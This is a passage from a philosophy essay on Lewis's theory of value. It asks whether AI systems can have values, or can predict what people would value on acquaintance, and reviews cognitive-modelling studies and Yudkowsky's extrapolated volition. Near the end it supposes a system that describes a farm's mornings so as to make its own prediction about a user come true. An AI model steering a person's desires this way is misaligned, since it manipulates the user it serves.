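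Johnston accepts that different creatures may have different goods. Vultures are drawn to things that disgust us, and he suggests that they may be sensing a good that we can't discern. He and Lewis could therefore agree that an artificial system might have values of its own. They would disagree about whether the system had discovered those values or its dispositions had made them values.

### If nobody can tell whether it has experience

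Nobody currently knows whether any artificial system has experience. Asking one is of limited use, because a system that learned from human writing could produce a moving account of its love of music whether or not it had ever felt anything. The accountant can decide about the farm without an answer, because what is valuable for her depends on her own dispositions, or those of people like her.

Whether the system has experience matters more for the system itself. If it has none, its indifference to music may be like a stone's, and on some theories of desire it has no values at all. If it has experience, the same indifference might be its considered response to something it knows well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent's life could go well or badly for it even without consciousness, so they think part of this is less uncertain than it looks. But an agent could have desires,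 and be better off when it satisfied them, without being acquainted with anything in Lewis's sense.

The uncertainty also affects whether treating artificial systems well is a value for us. It might be, since people can want these systems to be treated well, and can want to want it. To find out by Lewis's method, we would have to imagine fully how things would be if we treated them well. One person might picture a system that is grateful for a rest, and another a machine standing idle, each in as much detail as they can. They can't both be accurate, and we can't tell which of them to trust until we know whether the system has experience.

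## Whether a system can predict what people would value on acquaintance

The accountant may not care whether a system can imagine farm life, as long as it can tell her correctly whether she would value it. On Lewis's theory, that is a question about human dispositions, and people often know about a disposition without having it or triggering it. An engineer can tell which of two glasses would break on a stone floor without dropping either. An optician colour-blind from birth can learn which samples would look yellow to most people in daylight. Similarly, a system might know what people would value on full acquaintance even if it was not acquainted with anything.

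### Knowing a disposition from outside

On the standard account, a disposition consists of a trigger and a response. A brave person, for example, is disposed to face a challenge when in danger. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) applies this account to moral preferences and uses a questionnaire of thirteen scenarios to identify people's dispositions. In one scenario, a post office's queue machine breaks down, and respondents say whether they would stop to help a clerk who is writing out numbers by hand.

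For Lewis, the trigger for the disposition to value something is the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it that is humanly possible, and no questionnaire can give people that. Asking them whether they value farm life triggers a different disposition, the disposition to say something about farm life while knowing little about it.

A system might still work out the right disposition by inference. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He has never met the cousin or seen how he behaves around scorpions. He infers the answer from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health, and he thinks artificial systems could learn people's values in this way too. He proposes that the value of an outcome *o* to a person is

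*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every other outcome *x* that *o* affects.

Here *r*(*o*) is the value of the outcome to the person in itself, and Impact(*o*, *x*) is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of *x*. Suppose a woman assigns a value of −10 to having flu and 0 to not having it, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The impact is (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20), which is 1.5. If the injection has no value to her in itself, having it is also worth 1.5 to her.

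A system could use the same method to work out how much the accountant would mind the farm's debts. The method would help much less with the company of the cows, which she might come to love for its own sake. That love would belong in *r*(*o*), and the formula gives no way to find *r*(*o*) for something she has never known. Lewis's condition matters most for values of this kind, since she doesn't need to imagine a loan vividly to find out what it would do to her plans.

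At the end of his paper, de Font-Reaulx asks whether a system should go by what people want or by what they would want if their beliefs were more accurate, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. A system looking for values in Lewis's sense needs something like what people would want with more accurate beliefs, but most of the evidence it could learn from is about what they already want.

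### What the records leave out

Surveys, reviews and conversations record what people value with whatever acquaintance they happen to have, which is often slight. Suppose we ask 100 people whether they approve of a certain way of life, and only 20 of them have lived it:

| Group | People | Approve | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have never lived this way | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Have lived this way | 20 | 5 | 25% |
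| Everyone | 100 | 61 | 61% |

A system that learns to predict the group's answers will learn that 61 per cent approve. Answers from a million more people in the same proportions would only make that estimate more certain. The usual test, which measures how well the system predicts the answers of people it wasn't trained on, would also reward it for predicting 61 per cent.

The system could instead use only the answers of people who have lived this way, and predict 25 per cent. But those 20 people chose the life, so they may differ from the other 80. Perhaps they liked the idea more than most people do, in which case a smaller share of the 80 would approve after trying it. Or perhaps they had extravagant hopes, and the 80 would be less disappointed. The table is compatible with all of the 80 approving once they knew the life, and with none of them approving, so approval in the whole group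 could be anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent.

We would know more if people had been assigned to the life at random. Suppose an employer picks 20 of the 80 by lot to live this way for a year, and 9 of them approve of it afterwards. Our best estimate for the 80 would then be 45 per cent, or 36 people. Adding the 5 who already knew the life and approved of it gives 41 out of 100, far from both 61 and 25. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 people the true share among the 80 could easily be 30 or 60 per cent. It also isn't quite what Lewis's theory requires, since approving of a life is not the same as wanting to want it, and living it for a year may change people in ways that imagining it would not.

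A language model has more evidence than the table contains, because it has also learned from memoirs, letters and arguments in which people describe changing their minds. It might learn from these how acquaintance usually changes people's attitudes, and use that to predict how it would change the attitudes of people who have never had it. Lewis's theory doesn't rule this out. Whether models can do it is an empirical question, and most existing experiments test only parts of the ability.

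### Predicting how things seem to people

To predict how people would respond to a life, a system probably needs some idea of how the things in that life would look, sound, taste and feel to them. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three of OpenAI's models to rate how similar pairs of things would seem to people, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). The models were given only descriptions, such as the code for a colour, and three human ratings as examples. The best correlations with people's judgements were 0.92 for the pitch of notes, 0.89 for loudness and for colours, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for tastes and 0.42 for the sounds of different instruments. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

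The researchers collected new human judgements of pitch and consonants, so the models could not have seen these judgements in training. On both, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as one half of the human judges agreed with the other half. There is no such comparison for taste or instruments, so it is hard to say how far the models fell short there.

Jackson's Mary could probably have done some of this in her black-and-white room, since she would have learned from her books that orange looks more like red than like green. But someone can know that two wines taste alike without knowing whether anyone would want more of either, and the latter is what matters for Lewis's purposes.

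A larger study by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) comes closer to the question of appeal. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compares human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by four models from OpenAI and Google. The general scales included how good, exciting or easy to imagine the thing was. The sensory scales measured how far people experience it through a particular sense, such as smell, and the movement scales how far they experience it through moving a particular part of the body, such as the legs. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less well than those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of such a gap in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, but the same was true of only 4 of 24 on the sensory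 scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text, and its lead over the text-only GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely connected with sight. This suggests that the images helped, though the two models probably differed in other ways. However, *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, a 2025 benchmark paper, reports that models still did rather poorly on knowledge of this kind, and that training on several kinds of data had not yet helped as much as it could.

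All four models Xu and colleagues tested did well at rating whether a word stands for something good or bad. But people gave those ratings with whatever acquaintance they had, so this result doesn't show that the models can predict what people would value on fuller acquaintance. If most people think fondly of farms after a few summer visits, a model that rates "farm" highly is doing what the system in the example does when it predicts 61 per cent.

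The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still describe things differently from how people do. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They asked each model what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns and sorted the answers into types. The models gave more verbal associations than people do and mentioned emotions and inner states less. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at more than 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

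The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues prompted them directly to rate 751 nouns on qualities such as emotion, touch and taste. The best correlation was 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. So the models seem to have much of this information but omit it unless prompted. If the accountant asks a model whether she would like farm life, it might help to ask separately about the cold, the tiredness and the animals.

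Training can also narrow the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained the small model GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how they experience things through the senses and the body. The correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724 for English words. The correlation for taste rose less than most, from 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because most words had taste ratings near zero, which gave the model little to learn from. Training on the same kind of information presented as questions and answers helped much less.

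The model gained more reports from people who have the relevant senses, but no new senses. So a system without those senses can still predict accurately where there are plenty of reports. But reports from people who have imagined a life as fully as possible are much harder to find.

#### Imagery tasks

Some psychological tasks seem to require a mental picture. In a 1989 task by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah, people imagine a capital D, rotate it a quarter turn to the left and put a capital J underneath. Many then recognize the shape as an umbrella. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales wrote dozens of new puzzles of this sort and gave them in words to language models and to 100 people. The best models did better than the average person.

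Since people with aphantasia manage some such tasks too, success on these puzzles doesn't show that the models form pictures. It also tells us little about predicting values, because the puzzles are about how shapes fit together, like Kamiya's paper dragon, and solving them doesn't require predicting how it would feel to own the umbrella. GPT-4 was also good at predicting how easy people would find it to imagine what a word stands for, but a system can learn that people find beaches easy to picture without picturing one.

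### Predicting what people choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychological experiments in plain language, with more than ten million choices by 60,092 people. They trained Meta's language model Llama on most of this material and called the result Centaur. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between options like slot machines and try to learn which pays best.

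Centaur gave an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64 per cent to the choices made by people who were not in its training data. The figure was about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur also did better than Llama on some new kinds of experiment, including one on logical reasoning.

When Centaur predicts someone's next choice, it usually has a record of that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this could make a model seem better than it is. Suppose a man keeps playing one slot machine until it stops paying, then switches to another. A model that always predicts he will repeat his last choice will be right nearly every time. But if the model plays the game itself, it will never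 leave the first machine. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a game like this, it adapted only weakly after the odds changed, and in some runs did not adapt at all.

Binz and colleagues had reported better results from a different game, in which Centaur scored 54.12 on average and people scored 52.78. Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on that game and found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. A system can apparently score about as well as people while playing differently. This is a problem for predicting acquainted responses because nobody has a record of the accountant's earlier choices as someone fully acquainted with farm life, so a system would have to predict her response without one.

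The system would also have to predict cases unlike those it was trained on. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same collection of experiments. All fourteen predicted new participants in those experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three did so on eighteen experiments from outside the collection. Hiding what participants saw and what feedback they got removed about three quarters of the improvement from training, so the models were not just continuing patterns in people's choices. Still, Oh and Gobet advise trusting such models only for the kinds of experiment in their training data, which include nothing like a year on a farm.

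According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Centaur is really completing stories about people in experiments, so it can predict only those patterns of behaviour that are preserved when the behaviour is described in words. This is a serious limit if nobody can put what farm life is like into words. But a person's response, such as "I wish I wanted that", is usually easy to put into words, even when what she is responding to is not. A system could learn from many cases which descriptions of lives go with which responses, though it would probably make mistakes when two lives sound alike but feel different.

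*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is on the way to being a model of behaviour without cognition. That may well disqualify Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less here, because a system can predict what people would value without explaining how they come to value it. Still, if we don't know why a system's predictions succeed, we have less reason to trust them about lives unlike any it was tested on.

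#### Predicting a particular person

The accountant would probably put her question to an ordinary chatbot, and the training that produces chatbots may also make their predictions less accurate. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. They found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting what people do, and that the loss is greater in newer models. One possible reason is that assistants learn to give correct answers, while people often give wrong ones. A chatbot may therefore tell the accountant what a sensible person would want instead of what she would want.

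Binz and colleagues also gave models details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices. If the accountant wants to know whether farm life is a value for her, and not only for people in general, telling a model that she is a 38-year-old accountant won't help much.

A system might make better predictions if it had the person's own words. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained to predict some of a person's answers from their other answers or from things they had written. Its average accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models. In fifteen experiments held out of its training, Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly about nine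 times out of ten.

A system like this might make good use of the accountant's diaries, but it learns to predict the answers people actually give. If she would answer enthusiastically about farms after one weekend in June, an accurate system will predict enthusiasm.

### Forecasting changed values

A better test would ask a system to predict how people's answers change once they know more. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) used a survey of the same Americans, repeated six times between 1986 and 2019. They gave language models a person's earlier answers and asked them to predict that person's 2019 answer. Larger models did better, but performance improved more slowly with scale on this task than on most tasks about opinions or choices in experiments.

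Predicting people's later survey answers from their earlier ones only partly tests what acquaintance does. Some respondents will have retired, fallen ill or become grandparents since the previous survey, but others' lives will have changed little, and a model can predict many of their answers by repeating their previous ones. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) instead describes models that forecast how the values of groups in China and the United States will change from one survey to the next, using their earlier answers and the events in between. But a group's answers can change because of an election or a recession without anyone in it becoming better acquainted with the thing they are judging.

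Studies of chatbots provide a smaller and more suitable case. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a study in which people rated a chatbot's answers when they got them and again after acting on them. They often changed their ratings, especially of how accurate and relevant the answers were. A system that could predict the second rating from the first would be predicting what someone thinks of a thing after finding out more about it, though the thing is only a piece of advice.

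Researchers could run the same kind of test on ways of life. They would ask people who had not yet tried a certain life whether they want it, and whether they want to want it. The system would forecast each person's later answers, and the researchers would ask the same questions again after a year. To avoid studying only people who were keen from the start, they could choose at random who tries the life, as the employer did in the example.

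Suppose that 14 of the 20 people the employer sent approved of the life beforehand. A year later, 7 of those 14 still approve and 2 of the other 6 now approve, for a total of 9. Someone who predicted that nobody would change their mind would be right about 11 of the 20. Someone who predicted that all 20 would disapprove, only because most people who already knew the life did, would also be right about 11. A system would have to do clearly better than this, over many more people, before we could say that it had learned how acquaintance changes a particular person's mind.

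Even a system that passed would be predicting how people respond to living a life, not to imagining it. For Lewis's purposes, it might be better to have people spend several weeks imagining the life, with the help of films, visits and long conversations, until their answers stopped changing. Researchers could randomly assign people to do this much more easily than they could assign them to parenthood. These people still wouldn't be as fully acquainted with the life as possible, so anyone using the system to predict what people would value on the fullest acquaintance would have to hope, as Lewis did about his own method, that fuller imagining wouldn't reverse the answers.

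The researchers would also have to keep the forecasts secret until the end, because a woman who reads that she will come to love early mornings may start looking for signs that she does.

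## Whether something else can take the condition's place

Other evidence might replace imaginative acquaintance as a way of finding out what is valuable without replacing it in the definition of value. Instead of trying to imagine the farm, the accountant could ask a woman who left an office for a dairy herd how she likes it. This may be a better way to find out about farm life, but it leaves the definition unchanged. Similarly, a shopper can learn from a label that the shirt in a sealed box is yellow, but the label doesn't make it yellow. Anyone who wants to remove acquaintance from the definition has to propose another condition and explain why people's responses under that condition should determine what is valuable.

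### Asking someone who has been there

In 2009, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that compared imagining an event with asking someone who had experienced it. Thirty-three female undergraduates took part in five-minute speed dates with eight male students. Before her date, each woman saw either the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his height and favourite song, or only a rating, from 1 to 100, of how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then predicted her own enjoyment on the same scale. According to Time (2009), the prediction errors were 49 per cent smaller among those who saw only the rating.

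After the women made their predictions, the experimenters showed them whatever they had not yet seen, so they all went on their dates with the same information. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* adds that flattering profiles probably don't explain the result, since the women enjoyed their dates more than they expected. Even so, 84 per cent of the women thought a profile would be the better guide to a future date.

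In a second experiment, 88 students wrote stories and waited to hear which of three personality types a reader would assign them. Half read descriptions of the types. The others learned only how one earlier student had felt on getting the least flattering result. All 88 predicted how they would feel about that result, and then all of them got it. The second group's predictions were 63 per cent closer to how they actually felt.

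Gilbert calls relying on other people's reactions surrogation. In a passage that Bownds (2009) quotes in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and his colleagues explain that surrogation works better than imagining when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse in the opposite case. They don't claim to know which case is more common.

The women with profiles had very little to go on. Learning a man's favourite song doesn't acquaint anyone with an evening in his company, so the experiment doesn't show that surrogates would do better than people who had imagined an option as thoroughly as Lewis asks. The other woman's rating was also useful only because she had met the man. With surrogation, the accountant needn't get acquainted with farm life herself, but somebody else must have done so first. Surrogation can't help with a world of perfect harmony, because nobody has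 lived in one.

Outside the laboratory, people who hear how someone felt about something usually also learn what it was. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, tested what happens when people have both kinds of information. In the first of five studies, they asked people to imagine developing a medical condition and to predict how happy they would be a year later, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Some read only that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average. Others read both. Among the 591 people included in the analysis, those who had only the description predicted the least happiness, those who had only the figure made the predictions closest to it, and those who had both fell in between. Even the people with only the figure predicted less happiness than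 the patients had reported.

Nobody in the study developed kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to treat 6.5 as the right answer. This assumes that other people's experience is a good guide to one's own, which someone sceptical about surrogation might deny. Still, the study suggests that the accountant will give too little weight to what farmers tell her, because she can't ask them about farming without picturing a farm.

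The farmer she asks may not need to resemble her. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) reports that a stranger's reaction can be as good a guide as a friend's. But she should ask someone who is still farming. Gilbert says in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that a surrogate's experience must be recent, because people are bad at remembering how happy they were.

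### Enjoying a thing and valuing it

All these studies are about how people feel, whereas Lewis's definition is about what they would desire to desire. The kidney patients were fairly happy, but we don't conclude that kidney disease is a value, and presumably few of the patients want to want it. Sitting with a dying friend may be miserable, but many people would hate to be someone who didn't want to do it. An experienced drug user might predict very accurately how much Lewis's addict would enjoy the next dose, but the addict wouldn't learn from this whether he would want to want it.

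Instead of asking the farmer how happy she is, the accountant could ask whether she is glad to want this life or wishes she wanted another. The answer would be closer to what Lewis's theory requires, but it might be a worse guide to the accountant's own response. Gilbert and his colleagues think surrogates work partly because our feelings depend on ancient bodily mechanisms. People everywhere prefer warmth to cold and winning to losing, even though their beliefs and opinions vary widely. But what people want to want seems to depend a good deal on those beliefs and opinions. A monk and a nightclub owner may enjoy a warm room equally, though only the monk wishes he cared less about comfort. So there is less reason to expect one person's values to predict another's than to expect one person's enjoyment to predict another's, and the speed dates provide no evidence about whether values do.

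### Being told the answer

If an artificial system could overcome these problems and reliably tell each person what she would value on full acquaintance, it would be much like the oracle that Svavarsdóttir thinks unwelcome to anyone who wants to do the thinking and feeling herself. She compares it to an oracle who names the killer when a reader on the first page of a thriller has just wondered aloud who did it. The reader asked, but she was hoping to find out by reading the book.

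A detective with a real murder to solve would be glad to be told the killer's name. The accountant is in some ways like the detective, since she could lose her savings if she gets the answer wrong. In other cases, the answer is all that anyone can get. De Font-Reaulx mentions research on predicting the preferences of patients who can no longer express them. An unconscious patient can't go through any imaginative exercise, and her family just wants to know what she would have wanted.

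But the accountant may also be trying to work out what to care about for the next thirty years, and in that respect she is more like the reader. The message "you would value farm life" wouldn't give her even a vicarious experience of valuing it. If she sold her flat because of the message, she would be acting on a belief about herself without yet seeing what is good about farming.

The comparison with a thriller fails in one respect, because being told the answer needn't spoil the accountant's inquiry. People keep listening to a difficult composer because a friend whose taste they trust says the effort is worthwhile, and some come to hear what the friend hears. A reliable prediction could likewise give the accountant a reason to keep imagining the farm after her first attempts left her unmoved.

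A system could also help her imagine and leave the judgment to her. It could ask what she pictures when she thinks of February, add what she has left out, and suggest questions to ask farmers who gave up. This seems a better use of the system for someone who wants to understand her own values, but it gives the system a great deal of influence. Velleman objected that different ways of representing the same facts may arouse different desires. A system that had already predicted her response could choose to describe the mornings that would produce it, and its prediction would come true whether or not it had been right about her.

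### Knowing more and thinking faster

The best-known substitute for the condition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a machine far more intelligent than people should be built to start by working out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together.

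Yudkowsky explains this with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there. If Fred knew it was in box B, he would ask for that box instead, and Yudkowsky calls this choice Fred's volition, as distinct from his actual decision. If Fred thought faster, he might see a simpler way of getting something he wants. In another case, Fred wants to kill Steve, whom he hates, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he were more the person he wished he was, the thought of killing Steve would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the clause about growing up together because people change through dealing with one another, and Fred's views after years alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

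In Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, so this isn't a simple majority vote. He also wanted it to be easier for our extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant descendants would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that gives us a reason not to destroy all the cheesecake, but little reason to fill our lives with it.

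Yudkowsky, like Lewis, notes that we may want things we don't want to want. Lewis asks what Fred would want to want. Yudkowsky would also work out what Fred would want after becoming the person he wished to be, and the answers can differ. Suppose a shy man wants to want company. If he became sociable, he might start to want fame as well, which he had never wanted to want. Lewis wouldn't count this new desire as valuing fame, but Yudkowsky's extrapolation might include it. Yudkowsky is aware of such drift and would give "distant" wishes less power to bring things about, where a wish's distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now.

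The proposal is less clear about acquaintance. Fred needs only one fact about the boxes and doesn't have to imagine anything. Sidgwick's champagne drinker already has the relevant fact, and if he thought faster he would only reach the same ineffective conclusion sooner. Yudkowsky could reply that knowing more includes knowing what things are like, which would fit his intention to extrapolate everything that changes our choices, including our emotions. But then his condition includes acquaintance rather than replacing it.

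Yudkowsky could also leave the matter to us, because he wanted our volition to be extrapolated "as we wish that extrapolated." If people would want acquaintance to count, it would count. But programmers have to write a first version of the procedure before they can use it to find out what people wish, and Yudkowsky allows that different first versions might lead to different final ones. If the first version gives the accountant every fact about farming but no idea of what it is like, she may see no need for imagining and approve of the procedure as it stands, but she might have insisted on keeping vivid imagining if the first version had included it. Her approval therefore doesn't show which procedure was right, and someone offering a revised definition of value, as Enoch allowed, would need another reason to prefer one of them.

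### Sobel's objections again

A procedure for extrapolating one person's wishes looks much like an Ideal Advisor. crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser ask whether Sobel's objections apply to it too. They think their parliament of possible selves avoids most of these objections, but they admit it may not answer his worry that an ideal self would think the actual person better off dead.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He suggests that the worry arises because people judge gains and losses relative to their present position, and typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. For someone used to a life that rates 100, a life that rates 60 is a loss of 40, which feels like 80, while for someone whose life rates 40, it is a gain of 20. Yudkowsky would have the machine evaluate the outcomes themselves, while keeping an accurate model of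 how the actual person would experience them. This should remove the distortion, but it may also remove something people care about, since many would rather have a life that gets better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same years in a different order.

Yudkowsky also has an answer to the problem of rival lives. Sobel's objection assumes that some lives can be judged properly only by someone who has lived them. Yudkowsky points out that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want a machine to treat this as a reason to give him any. He would prefer it to use his *present* values to judge possible future experiences, including the experience of satisfying desires he doesn't yet have.

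Lewis could say the same, since on his theory the addict's desire for the drug doesn't make the drug a value. The reply also avoids Rosati's problem of an advisor with no settled character, because the person making the judgement keeps her present values. But heroin is an easy case. The accountant's present values might give no weight to the company of cows only because she has never had it, and a method that rules out the addict's enthusiasm might also rule out the farmer's. The machine would have to distinguish insights from other changes in a person's outlook, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how it would do that.

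He also admits that he doesn't know how the machine's model of a person could have values about conscious experiences without being conscious, which is the problem of acquaintance again. He wants the model to be abstract so that the machine doesn't accidentally create people while deciding what would be good for them, a concern crazy88 and Muehlhauser share. A simulated accountant detailed enough to find out what ten winters on a farm are like might be a person who has to live through them. If the model leaves out the experience, we need another reason to trust its verdict on the winters. A system could still predict the verdict from other people's reports, but it would then be relying on their acquaintance.

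The extrapolation doesn't make order irrelevant, either. The violinist in the earlier example preferred whichever life she got to know first. If the order is a matter of chance, her volition has what Yudkowsky calls "spread," meaning that it could turn out in several ways. Bykvist's example of someone who would prefer to be single if married, and married if single, is a case of what Yudkowsky calls "muddle." Yudkowsky's own example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. Yudkowsky doesn't try to eliminate spread and muddle. Where there is too much of either, he wants the machine to leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut itself down. This is sensible for a machine, which can wait, but a theorist who wants the extrapolated wishes to determine which life is better would still have no answer for the violinist.

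### Working from what people already want

A more modest substitute would keep the person's basic desires and correct only her beliefs. Yudkowsky describes a version of this in the same comments. A machine models how someone makes decisions, separates her basic desires from her beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and works out what she would then choose. If she is about to drink bleach because she thinks it is water, the machine will conclude that she wants water.

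De Font-Reaulx's method of inferring some values from others shows how much such a correction can matter. Suppose the accountant values a quiet life at 10 and its absence at 0, and thinks her chance of quiet is 90 per cent on the farm and 30 per cent in the city. As a way of getting quiet, the farm is worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6 to her. If machinery and early lorries mean the true chance on the farm is only 40 per cent, the figure falls to 10 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 1.

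This calculation raises few of the coherence objections, because nobody has to live rival lives, take on an incompatible character or choose an order in which to imagine things. It also has a practical advantage. A system that only records choices may infer from the accountant's nightly reading about farms that she wants a farm for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx would have the system consider whether she wants quiet, in which case a cottage might suit her better.

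But explanations of this kind come to an end. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises because he wants to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. If we defined value by what follows from a person's present basic desires and true beliefs, nothing new could appear at the end of such a chain. For Lewis, this definition would have the same drawback as Shemmer's. It would achieve coherence by giving up the part of Lewis's theory that caused the trouble, but that part also let people discover new values.

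De Font-Reaulx doesn't propose such a definition. He takes a person's values to be psychological facts, and says the value she gives an outcome is how she would judge it if she encountered it. This is a dispositional account like Lewis's, but it replaces imagining the outcome with encountering it. So on this account, inference is a way to find out what people would value, but it doesn't replace the encounter that determines it.

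Many researchers who try to align artificial systems with human values use a much simpler substitute, people's preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that most use preferences instead of defining values. They added a question about definitions to their checklist only after noticing how few of the papers defined values. Their sample probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because they chose it from papers that cite four influential works, three of which mention human preferences or human feedback in their titles.

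In the training these papers discuss, people typically compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. Reading both answers may give them enough acquaintance to judge which is clearer. It gives them much too little to judge answers about whether to take up farming, because someone who has never worked in a cold milking shed can still prefer the more encouraging answer. Smart and colleagues also describe a move towards using language models as the judges. A model's preference between the two answers is based on even less experience of farming than the accountant's desire, which her friends discounted because it was based on one weekend in June.
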